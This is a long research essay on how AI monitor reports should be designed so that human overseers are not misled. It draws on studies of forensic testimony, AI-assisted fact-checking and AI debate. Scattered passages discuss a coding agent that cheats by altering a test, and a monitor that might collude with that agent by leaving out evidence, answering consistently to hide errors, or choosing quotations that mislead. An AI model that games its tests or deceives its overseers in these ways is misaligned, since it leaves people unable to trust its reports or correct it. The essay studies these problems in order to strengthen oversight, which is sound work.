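In *Ineffectiveness of the “Consistent with” Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony* (2025), Garrett, Scurich and Faigman tested the phrase "consistent with", which Maryland's highest court had allowed in *Abruquah*. An Illinois trial judge described their results in *State v. Kimberley* (2025), in a passage quoted by Stetson University's *Words Count*. In the second of two studies, 47.3% of mock jurors voted guilty when the examiner "identified" the gun, 47.6% when the examiner said the marks were "consistent with" it, and 32.7% when the examiner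 used the phrase "cannot exclude".

The judge in *Kimberley*, who also had doubts about the method's error rate and subjectivity, barred the examiner's identification opinion. Prosecutors could still show that the cartridge cases were all .40 calibre. That statement about calibre is closer to an evidence-only report than any phrase in the experiments, and a juror is much less likely to take it to mean a match to one particular gun.

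A company that tells its monitor to write "consistent with cheating" should expect some overseers to read it as "cheated". Careful wording can still be useful. CSAFE, the American forensic statistics centre whose researchers led the 2020 study, reports that the researchers think examiners can use more cautious words without losing credibility or convictions, and so have little reason to overstate. This reassurance is odd, since examiners lose nothing only because jurors hardly noticed the cautious words.

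Results for fingerprints have been different. Temple Law School's *Certainty and Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence* (2019) describes a study in which people gave a match less weight when examiners toned down their language than when they claimed that nobody else in the world had the same print. Perhaps the original claim was so extreme that people noticed its absence.

Cross-examination did not reliably help jurors either. In the second firearms experiment, 1,260 people each read one of three conclusions, and some also read a defence lawyer's cross-examination of the examiner. CSAFE's *Mock Jurors’ Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (2020) says that the cross-examination did not consistently help them discount the examiner's conclusions. Temple Law School's account of the fingerprint study says that cross-examination made no difference there. This matters because the drafters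 of the American rules relied on cross-examination to expose opinions with weak grounds.

### When the content is too hard

Psychologists often explain such results with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion developed by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo. According to the theory, people rely more on surface cues, such as the speaker's manner and credentials, when they lack the knowledge or mental energy to assess the content of a message. Jurors who can't tell whether two sets of scratches match might therefore rely on the examiner's long career, which was the same in every version of the firearms case.

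Several experiments partly fit the theory. The US National Institute of Justice describes one by Schweitzer in which a forensic scientist's experience appeared to influence mock jurors more than whether the method had been validated, though the experience did not seem to change their verdicts. In *The Message or the Messenger* (2025), an expert's doctorate had no significant effect on verdicts, while an expert who had worked more closely with the evidence had somewhat more influence. Jurors' satisfaction with the expert's explanation predicted verdicts better. Each extra point on the satisfaction scale was associated with 1.88 times the odds of a guilty vote, the verdict the testimony supported. Jurors may be satisfied because the content is good, because the delivery is pleasant or because they already favoured the conclusion.

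Younan and Martire (2021), in *Likeability and Expert Persuasion*, separated content from manner more carefully. Across two studies, 456 people eligible for jury service considered a psychologist's prediction that a convicted murderer would be violent again, then chose between a death sentence and life in prison. The better psychologist had 14 years of relevant experience, interviewed the murderer for 15 hours and used a validated method. The worse one spent 30 minutes with the murderer and got a law enforcement official on the same case to confirm the assessment. Each psychologist was presented as either humble and friendly or condescending, independently of the quality of their evidence.

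Participants found the better evidence more persuasive. They also rated unlikeable experts lower, whether the evidence was good or bad, but likeability did not reliably predict the sentences they chose. Their ratings of the soundness of the expert's field, the expert's trustworthiness, and the clarity and caution of the opinion did. People with plenty of information about quality used it, which suggests that the theory's most pessimistic predictions apply mainly when people have little such information.

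An AI monitor's reports also have surface cues, such as fluent prose, a confident tone and length. An evidence-only report would remove some of these, but a page of verified quotes could become another. An overseer who doesn't understand the quotes might still be impressed by how many there are and by the fact that each is marked as verified.

### Teaching jurors without telling them the answer

Experts can also help people by teaching them what to look for. In *Does expert psychological testimony inform or influence juror decision making?*, Kovera, Gresham and colleagues (1997) asked whether expert testimony educates jurors or simply persuades them. Participants watched a simulated sexual abuse trial in which the child who testified was either calm and confident or emotional and confused. Some participants heard no expert testimony. Others heard an expert give a standard summary of research,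 the same summary followed by a second one, or the summary followed by a hypothetical scenario connecting the research to the facts of the case.

Repeating the summary made jurors more favourable to the child's testimony, which looks like persuasion. The hypothetical scenario didn't do this, but it made jurors more sensitive to the behaviour that research associates with abuse, while both the single and repeated summaries made them less sensitive to it. Apparently jurors needed help to apply general knowledge to the case.

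The strictest version of the proposal would forbid scenarios, the technique that taught jurors most. Scenarios also pose a problem for courts because they can imply a conclusion without stating it, and lawyers have used hypothetical people who closely resemble the defendant to get around Rule 704(b). A monitor could use a scenario more openly, by pointing out that a total of 39 would fail the old test and pass the new one.

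Numbers may let an expert convey what evidence means without announcing a verdict. In *Communicating Opinion Evidence in the Forensic Identification Sciences*, McQuiston-Surrett and Saks (2008) describe several of their experiments, which showed that how forensic testimony is presented changes what people conclude from it. In related research summarised by ASU News in *Saks co-authors forensic science article*, testimony in words hurt the defence more than testimony in numbers. Experts' admissions of the limitations of forensic science had no appreciable effect.

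People often misread the numbers. The National Association of Science Writers' *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes work by the psychologist Kristy Martire in which more than half of the participants treated weakly incriminating evidence as a sign of innocence. They also judged likelihood ratios of 450 and 495,000 to be about equally incriminating, although the second is 1,100 times as large.

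Researchers can measure this kind of error by asking people for their odds before and after they see the evidence, then dividing the second by the first. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent cheated, learns of an edit with a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the estimate to 20%. The odds have risen from 1:19 to 1:4, so the overseer treated the edit as if its ratio were 4.75. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) call this figure the effective likelihood ratio in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* They reviewed 17 papers and concluded that the research doesn't yet show which format people understand best.

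The format of a conclusion may matter less when people have more to read. Kennedy and Champod cite an experiment by Bali and Martire (2025), who gave mock jurors a complete expert report instead of an isolated conclusion and found no effect of the conclusion's format. Readers of a whole report can use the rest of it to work out what a phrase or number means, or can overlook the phrase entirely, so changing one line in a monitor's report may have less effect than an experiment with a one-line report suggests.

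If a monitor supplies likelihood ratios, software should probably do the multiplication. The overseer could enter a starting probability and see the revised one, without needing an intuitive sense of the difference between 450 and 495,000.

### A language model as the juror

An AI overseer may read testimony differently from a person. Pompedda and colleagues gave the firearms case to the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tested each of the seven conclusions with and without a cross-examination. In half the runs, the model also received material from a 2016 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which criticised the scientific basis of firearms comparison. They collected 200 verdicts for each combination, 5,600 in total.

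The people in the original experiment had read neither the critical report nor a cross-examination, so their verdicts should be compared with the 1,400 runs in which the model had seen neither. Going by the paper's counts, the model voted guilty in about 37% of those runs, compared with 50.4% of the people. Its rate across all runs was only 9.4%, because almost all of its guilty verdicts came from those 1,400.

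| What the examiner said | People voting guilty | GPT-4o voting guilty |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison was inconclusive | 21% | 0% |
| The gun "cannot be excluded" | 39% | 0.5% |
| The markings are "consistent with" the gun | 55% | 24% |
| Identified, meaning "more likely than not" from the gun | 60% | 38% |
| Identified | 61% | 49% |
| Identified "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | 55% | 73% |
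| Identified, in Justice Department wording | 62% | 76% |

Wording affected the model's verdicts far more than people's. The model was half as likely to convict on "consistent with" as on "identified", so judges' attempts to soften testimony would have worked better on it. But it was much more likely to convict on "a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty", a phrase some judges required in order to limit testimony. The Justice Department's wording, introduced to replace more categorical claims, had the same effect. A company that restricts a monitor's vocabulary should therefore test the permitted phrases on the model that will read them.

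The model's probability estimates were much closer to people's than its verdicts were. After an identification, it put the chance that the defendant fired the gun at 62% on average across all its runs, and people put it at 69%. Much of the gap in verdicts may come from the probability the model required before it would convict. Overseers could avoid some of this confusion by reporting a probability and letting the company decide what level justifies action.

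Unlike the people, GPT-4o was highly sensitive to cross-examination. It voted guilty in 521 of 2,800 runs without a cross-examination and in 4 of 2,800 with one. The lawyer asked good questions, which revealed that the examiner had no formal rules for declaring a match, dismissed some differences between the bullets as not meaningful and claimed never to have made an error. The experiment didn't include a misleading cross-examination of a sound expert, so we don't know whether the model recognised good criticism or would have accepted any criticism.

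The report on firearms comparison had an even larger effect. With it, the model voted guilty in only one of 2,800 runs. According to the report, only one properly designed study had measured examiners' accuracy, and their rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 46. Lord Cooper wanted experts to supply this kind of information, and the model seems to have lacked it. On 90 true-or-false questions about the report's contents, GPT-4o got 55.6% right without the report, no better than guessing, and 93.3% with it. Newer models would probably do better on forensic science without a report, but they could still do no better than guessing on questions about a company's own software or the error rate of its monitor.

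Two hundred runs of one model are also not the same as 200 jurors. They show how consistently that model responds to a text, and another model might respond quite differently.

### Did anyone reach the right verdict?

Most of these experiments measure whether testimony changes verdicts, not whether the verdicts are correct. In the firearms case, the defendant is fictional and the story doesn't establish whether he fired the gun. The "cannot be excluded" wording led fewer people to convict him, but that could have made their verdicts either more or less accurate.

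We can't simply count the convictions as mistakes, because the right verdict depends partly on how likely the other facts made it that the defendant was the robber, and the case gave jurors little basis for estimating this. If that probability was 1%, an identification with Aggadi and colleagues' likelihood ratio of 97 would raise it to about 49%, and a juror should acquit. If it was 10%, the identification would raise it to about 92%, and jurors could reasonably disagree about whether that was enough to convict.

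*Individual versus group decision making* defines a "scientifically accurate" verdict as one that agrees with the expert whose testimony rests on a high-quality study. Mock jurors reached more accurate verdicts by this standard after a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weaker expert's evidence, partly because it made their discussions more productive. This may help explain why cross-examination had so little effect in the firearms experiment, where people decided alone. An overseer working alone may likewise benefit less from a good challenge than two overseers who have to discuss it.

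In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, participants rated testimony based on research as stronger than testimony based on clinical intuition, but their verdicts didn't consistently reflect the difference. Experiments that only ask overseers how convincing they find a report could therefore miss how the report affects their decisions. In fact-checking experiments, researchers know which claims are true, so they can count overseers' errors directly.

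Softer wording is also a poor substitute for observation alone. "Cannot be excluded" and "inconclusive" are both conclusions. Even the psychiatrists who gave only a diagnosis had inferred it from what the defendant said and did. To test an evidence-only report, researchers would have to show jurors photographs of the marks on both bullets and let them decide whether the same gun fired both, though most jurors would not know what to look for.

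## Fact-checkers shown evidence with and without the AI's verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, researchers at Google DeepMind ran the closest known test of an evidence-only report. They asked people to judge, with help from a second AI system, whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate, and varied how much of the second system's work people could see.

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Nobody had selected them for skill at fact-checking, but they could do their own research online.

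### An AI report in separable parts

The assistant was a specially trained version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model. It divided a sentence into separate claims, searched the web and selected relevant quotations. Then it explained what the quotations showed and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. Software checked every quotation against the search results.

In one of the paper's examples, the assistant checks a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. It quotes a US Department of Agriculture table listing 58.8 mg of the vitamin per 100 g of strawberries, and a health page giving the adult requirement as 40 mg a day. These are observations. The assistant then reasons that strawberries are a good source and concludes that the sentence is accurate.

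The assistant also reports its confidence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. The confidence was the percentage of the remaining answers that gave that verdict. These scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the verdicts with 60% confidence, for example, were right.

The main experiment had ten groups averaging 72 people, and each person checked about 36 sentences. One group had no help. Another saw the assistant's search results, and a third saw those results and the selected quotations, which is very close to an evidence-only report. Six groups saw various combinations of the evidence and reasoning, the verdicts and the confidence score. The last group saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

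The researchers focused on the 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right about only 60.5% of these, so people who always followed it would have done worse than people working alone.

### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
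| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row. Unassisted accuracy is 69.3% in one of the paper's charts but 67.3% in the appendix, and only the lower figure is consistent with the separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

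People who saw the search results and quotations did better than unassisted people when the AI was right, and no worse when it was wrong. No other display achieved both. Search results alone made little difference (68.7%), so the AI seems to have helped by picking out the relevant passages.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving a small, statistically insignificant improvement overall. Someone who saw only the overall figure might have concluded that the verdicts did no harm.

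Average accuracy also understates the danger of over-reliance, because an overseer's main job is to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose a monitor is right about 95% of coding runs, and seeing its verdict makes overseers 5 percentage points more accurate on those runs and 40 points less accurate on the rest. Their overall accuracy rises by almost 3 points, but they miss far more of the monitor's errors than they would have without its verdict.

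The group that saw everything except the confidence score received roughly what the mildest version of the proposal recommends. The quotations and verdicts appeared in separate sections, each verdict had a note that it could be incorrect, and several warnings said that the information might mislead. People still over-relied on the verdicts, even when offered a bonus for accuracy worth as much as their hourly pay.

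The study shows less clearly whether the reasoning or the verdict caused the over-reliance. People who saw a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also over-relied on it, though the evidence for this was weaker. When people saw only the overall verdict, or reasoning without any verdict, their accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell, but the drop could have been due to chance. The study therefore supports withholding the verdict more strongly than it supports also withholding the reasoning. The quotations-only group did significantly better overall than the groups that saw the debate or the verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the others.

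The debate display had no statistically significant effect on people's accuracy, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. Overall accuracy was 64.9%. People may have ignored the display, which contained twice as much text as the next longest one. Nobody had trained the assistant to argue for both sides, and there was only one round, so neither report could include a rebuttal of the other.

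People spent more time on each sentence with any form of assistance than with none. Those who saw evidence took much longer than unassisted people, and the researchers suggest they may have been following the links. This is consistent with people reading more carefully when they aren't given the answer, but extra time wasn't enough by itself, since the display with only search results took the longest and hardly improved accuracy.

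### How many judgments a study needs

The improvement from quotations had a *p*-value of 0.023, meaning that if quotations made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 2.3% of the time. But the researchers compared nine forms of assistance with no assistance, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by nine, giving 0.0056. The improvement from quotations doesn't meet this stricter threshold, but the harm from showing reasoning and verdicts when the AI was wrong does, with a *p*-value below 0.001.

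A standard formula shows how many judgments each group needs if a study is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual 5% threshold:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracy rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a rise from 69.3%, the figure in the chart, to 73.3%, the calculation is

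7.84 × (0.213 + 0.196) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 2,000

Detecting a rise from 67.3%, the figure in the appendix, takes only about 900 judgments per group, because the number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Each group in the study probably made about 1,200 judgments on the 280 sentences, which is enough to detect a 6-point rise but not a 4-point one.

The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent, and these weren't. Each person judged about 17 of the 280 sentences, and a careful person is likely to be careful on all of them. If the correlation between one person's results were just 0.05, 1,200 judgments would give only as much information as about 680 independent ones. The researchers' statistical model allowed for differences between people, but a company planning its own test should recruit more people rather than ask each person for more judgments.

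Only about 470 judgments per group concerned sentences that the AI got wrong. Even if those judgments were independent, a study with that many would often miss a difference of less than about 9 points. The study found that quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong, and the measured difference favored quotations, but the study could have missed a modest harm.

### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

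On the whole set, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals without help. People were more accurate than the assistant only where its confidence was low, so the researchers concentrated on uncertain sentences. They also tried routing, in which the system accepts the AI's verdict when confidence is above 62% and sends the other sentences to people.

This combined system was right 89.3% of the time when people worked unassisted and a majority vote decided each uncertain sentence. When people saw the search results and quotations, it reached 91.3%, significantly better than the AI alone. But some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part in this one. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which tends to make a system look slightly more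 accurate than it is.

Routing changes which display is best. If people's accuracy rates in the table held for any mix of right and wrong verdicts, showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts would work better than showing quotations alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI alone would be more accurate than people with either display, so showing the verdict would be the best choice only between those two figures. The real thresholds will differ, since people also find some sentences easier than others, but verdicts probably still help most where the AI is so reliable that it hardly needs an overseer.

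A company could use routing with monitors by running a monitor many times on each log. If nearly every run produces the verdict that the coding agent cheated, the company would act on that verdict. If the verdicts are mixed, it would send a person the monitor's quotations from the log without a verdict.

This is safe only if disagreement between runs signals error. If the monitor doesn't know that the 40 in the original test was a typing error, it could make the same mistake in every run, and the case would never reach a person who does know. A monitor that is hiding something could also be consistent on purpose. Companies would therefore also need to send people a random sample of the confident cases.

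### What changed with practice

In a later round, the researchers used the same pool of people, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, and quotations no longer produced a significant improvement. People who saw the full report, including the confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, less often than people who had no help.

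Perhaps experienced people could find the useful passages themselves, so the assistant's searching added little, while its mistaken verdicts could still mislead them. The bonus experiment fits this explanation. Among people offered a bonus for accuracy, those who saw quotations scored 72.4% and those without help scored 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The routing results were similar. In the later round, the combined system was right 90.3% of the time with unassisted people and 90.5% with people who saw quotations. Quotations might still save experienced overseers effort when the evidence is hard to find, as in an agent's log with thousands of steps. The study can't show this because its participants could search the web themselves.

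### Good evidence behind a wrong verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* counts the assistant as wrong when its final verdict is wrong, even if everything before the verdict is sound. The researchers acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about over-reliance. The assistant may have found the right quotations but misread them. People who saw only the quotations could then reach the right answer.

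In the strawberry example, the assistant might quote both figures correctly and still conclude that 58.8 mg is too little. A reader who sees only the quotations will easily avoid that mistake. But the assistant also found a source that gives a general range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g for strawberries. If it quoted only the lower end, the quotation could be accurate and the reader would still probably reach the wrong conclusion.

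The study contains an unknown mixture of these two kinds of error, so we can't use its result for wrong verdicts to judge how well people cope with misleading evidence. The assistant also wasn't trying to mislead anyone. It was trained to search until it had what it needed to judge each claim, including evidence against the claim, whereas a monitor protecting the coding agent would leave out evidence against the agent.

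Researchers could separate the two problems by asking experts to grade the quotations without seeing the verdict, then comparing how accurate people are when they see good sets and bad sets. They could also tell the assistant to select true quotations that support the wrong answer. If people who saw only those quotations did much worse than people working alone, the evidence-only format would be unsafe with a dishonest reporter, even if it worked well with an honest one.

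### The case for showing the AI's prediction

Another large fact-checking experiment seems to support the opposite policy. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied when an AI should decide a case itself and what it should tell people about the cases it leaves to them. In their 2026 revision, they recommend fully disclosing the AI's prediction on the uncertain cases left to people.

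Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, gave a probability for each statement, and the researchers calibrated these probabilities. Participants saw only a figure such as 57%, with no evidence or reasoning, but could search for information themselves. Afterwards they learned the right answer.

In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements. The researchers used these judgments to estimate how often people were right after seeing each probability from the AI. For instance, people were right 62% of the time when the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true.

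These estimates can be used to predict the effect of hiding information. Suppose the AI gives one statement a 40% chance of being true and another a 60% chance. A company could disclose both figures, or tell people only that each statement comes from a group of which half are true. Disclosing both is better if people who see 40% and 60% are right more than 62% of the time on average, since 62% is their accuracy when told 50%. This happens when a graph of accuracy against the disclosed probability bends upwards. The researchers found that it did, so they predicted that vaguer information would never beat the exact figure.

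In the second stage, they tested five policies on new participants:

| Who decides when the AI is confident | What people see on their cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Exact AI probability | 74.9% |
| AI | No AI probability for the statement | 74.7% |
| People | Exact AI probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% |
| People | No AI probability for the statement | 68.9% |

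The AI alone would have scored 73.3%. If people decided every case, they clearly did better when shown the AI's probability. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, disclosure on the rest added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The study's estimates therefore support its recommendation of full disclosure on uncertain cases, but following it makes almost no difference.

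Agarwal and colleagues also found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. The researchers attribute nearly all of this underweighting to people's overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

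### Why the two studies differ

The DeepMind researchers found people relying on the AI too much, and the MIT researchers found them relying on it too little, partly because they looked at different cases. The MIT participants lost most by ignoring confident predictions that were usually right. The DeepMind researchers left such cases out of their analysis and measured how people responded when the AI was close to guessing. Both findings could be true of the same person, who might trust the AI too little when it is confident and too much when it is nearly guessing.

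The two AI systems also gave people different information. A probability of 57% shows plainly that the AI is unsure, without giving people an argument that could persuade them. A verdict of "accurate", with several sentences of reasoning and numbered sources, can look convincing even when the assistant reached it in only 57% of its attempts. Some groups in the DeepMind experiment saw the confidence score alongside a verdict, and they still over-relied on the AI.

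The MIT participants had better opportunities to learn how far to trust the AI. They had to answer questions showing that they understood its probabilities, practised on five statements and were told the correct answer after every judgment. The DeepMind paper describes a tutorial and warnings but no feedback after each sentence.

So the results don't contradict each other. The MIT study compared showing people a number with showing them none, and had no group that saw evidence without a prediction. The DeepMind study had such a group, but never gave people a bare, calibrated probability. For monitors, both results are compatible with a report that quotes the altered test and gives a measured probability that the agent cheated, without the persuasive prose, though neither experiment tested such a report.

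People may also have less to add to this kind of work as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to estimate the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best system would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. An overseer can add more when the AI lacks information that a person has, or when the AI can't be trusted to report honestly.

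### Adding an explanation to a recommendation

If persuasive prose is the problem, adding an explanation to a bare recommendation should make people follow it more often without making them more accurate. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 people who screened 48 proposals for a global health competition. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that 72 of the screeners were experts. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with a written rationale.

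Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. Adding rationales to the recommendations increased compliance but didn't improve the quality of decisions. The rationales also seemed to lead screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

The conference version of the study reports that people did better with either kind of AI help than alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions and explanations didn't. Explanations also suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. An independent expert panel judged which decisions were correct, and its judgment is less certain than the answer to a factual question.

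This raises a difficulty for Lord Cooper's principle that experts should explain their conclusions so that others can test them, because the screeners had explanations and apparently did less testing. But he asked for a means of checking the conclusions, and a fluent rationale isn't one.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a task with definite answers. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a description of the person. Three-quarters also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

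The explanations, even the neutral ones, made no meaningful difference to accuracy, but there was evidence that they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Telling participants the right answer after every case didn't remove this effect, at least over 20 cases.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to limit deference is to withhold the AI's verdict until people have committed to an answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that this can reduce over-reliance, but committing first may not be enough.

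In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 106 freelancers answer 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each of two answers was right. They then read GPT-4's answer and explanation and estimated again. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a third estimate. They knew that the AI was usually right, but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

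After researching online, participants became more confident in the AI's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened among participants who were offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants were inclined to believe the AI and became surer of its conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

An overseer could make the same mistake with verified quotes. After reading that the agent cheated, they might find the altered line in the log exactly as quoted and feel that they have confirmed the verdict, when they have confirmed only that the agent changed the line.

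Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts who reviewed the questions thought only about 40% would steer a non-expert in a useful direction. A monitor that tells its overseer what to check may therefore waste the overseer's time even when it isn't trying to mislead.

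These results suggest that overseers should make their first decision after seeing the evidence and doing any research, but before seeing the verdict. The freelancers gave their first estimate before doing any research, on subjects that most of them knew little about, so they had hardly any reason to defend it once the AI disagreed. An overseer asked whether an agent cheated before reading the log would have just as little reason to defend their answer.

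In a small comparison group, ten freelancers researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as those who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored below 60%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answers made the best researchers less accurate, but a larger experiment could test this by showing people the answers only after they have done their research.

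In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people give a first answer to each of four questions and then discuss it with GPT-3.5. Half of them read the AI's arguments for both answers before the discussion. Those who read the arguments moved less towards the AI's preferred answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, and the arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. After the discussion, participants were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the AI's preferred answer.

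A company that records the overseer's first decision could also use a statistical rule to combine it with the AI's verdict, instead of letting the overseer reconcile the two. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible rule for combining their participants' probabilities with the AI's would be right 75.3% of the time. This is barely better than the 74.9% achieved by letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and people decide the rest. However, those participants had already seen the AI's probability when they gave their own. First decisions made without seeing it might contain more independent information, particularly if the overseer knows something that isn't in the log.

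## Debates in which judges can check what debaters report

In the simplest form of AI debate, the debaters can't make arguments. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way to oversee AI, included a game of this kind using pictures of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw each picture, but the judge didn't. One debater claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had seen four or six. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose which ones to show.

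The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It named the right digit 48.2% of the time with four random pixels and 59.4% with six. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 85.2% of the time with four and 88.9% with six, even though the liar could pick whichever wrong digit worked best. The debaters chose each move by searching through thousands of possible continuations and using the judge's output, so the results show roughly what happens when both sides play very well.

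Much of the honest debater's success came from a rule that made both sides name their digit before revealing any pixels. The rule kept a liar that had claimed "8" from switching to "3" when a pixel didn't fit an 8. Without it, the liar won whenever the judge ended up favouring any wrong digit, and the honest debater's success rate fell to 59.7% with four pixels and 74.4% with six.

This is a difficulty for the strictest version of the proposal, because a monitor that commits to nothing can keep changing the conclusion its quotations are meant to suggest. But the judge network never saw which digits the debaters had claimed, and the rules compared its scores for those two digits. A company could get a similar commitment by delaying the monitor's verdict instead of omitting it.

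Most of the successful lies were claims that the picture showed an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit, so an honest debater couldn't rule out an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. A liar has the same advantage when a report has no place to record what is missing.

### What the opponent adds

Irving and colleagues compared debate only with random pixels, so their experiment doesn't show how much the opponent contributed. A 2026 rerun of the game added a comparison with consultancy. The judge saw 4 of the 36 squares of a small picture of a digit, an item of clothing, or an animal or vehicle. A consultant chose its own answer and all four squares, whereas in a debate an opponent chose two of them. The main measure was how often the AI found it best to give the right answer.

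When the judge had trained only on random squares, stronger consultants were less accurate because they found unusual squares that fooled it. Their accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points across six sets of pictures, while accuracy in debates stayed roughly level. At full strength, debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than a single consultant. But it was never more than about 3 points better than a simple method with no opponent, averaging the judge's opinion over every possible set of four squares.

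Having an opponent no longer helped when the judge trained on squares that the AI systems had chosen. For digits, a judge that also saw the consultant's answer was right 94.4% of the time, while judges of the two-turn debates scored between 93.3% and 94.1%. The opponent seems to have protected judges from selective evidence only when they hadn't learned to expect it. Companies can train an AI overseer this way if they have enough reports on cases with known answers, but it's harder to give people thousands of practice cases.

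### How verified quotes work

Debates about written material can use quotations in place of pixels. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a debater puts markers around any passage it claims to quote. Software then searches the source for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the passage as verified if it finds an exact match and unverified if it doesn't. The judge is told to trust only verified quotes.

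Khan and colleagues found that their AI judge at first ignored the labels marking quotes as verified or unverified. When they took finished debates and relabeled one side's verified quotes as unverified, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. After they rewrote the judge's instructions to explain the system more fully, relabeling the dishonest side's quotes made the judge more accurate, and relabeling the honest side's quotes made it less accurate. Companies should run the same test on their own overseers to check that they use the labels.

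The matching method would need changes for computer code, because removing punctuation makes `total == 40` and `total != 40` look identical, though they mean opposite things. Software that checks a monitor's quotations from a coding log should compare every character.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, debaters could quote up to 250 characters of a story per turn, roughly two sentences. The judge saw all the quotes from both sides in a separate panel, in the order they appeared in the story, which helped judges see how the passages fitted together. A monitor could arrange its quotations from a log in the same way.

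### Stories the judge can't read

Both experiments used difficult questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't, and each question had one right and one wrong answer.

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. On average, debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story in a debate.

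Judges saw more evidence in consultancies than in debates but made worse judgments. Consultants quoted slightly more new text per round than the two debaters combined, and consultancies lasted longer, so their judges saw 5.8% of the story. They probably did worse because dishonest consultants could choose which evidence to show. In about 13 of the 25 consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to obtain key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which an opponent could have supplied in a debate.

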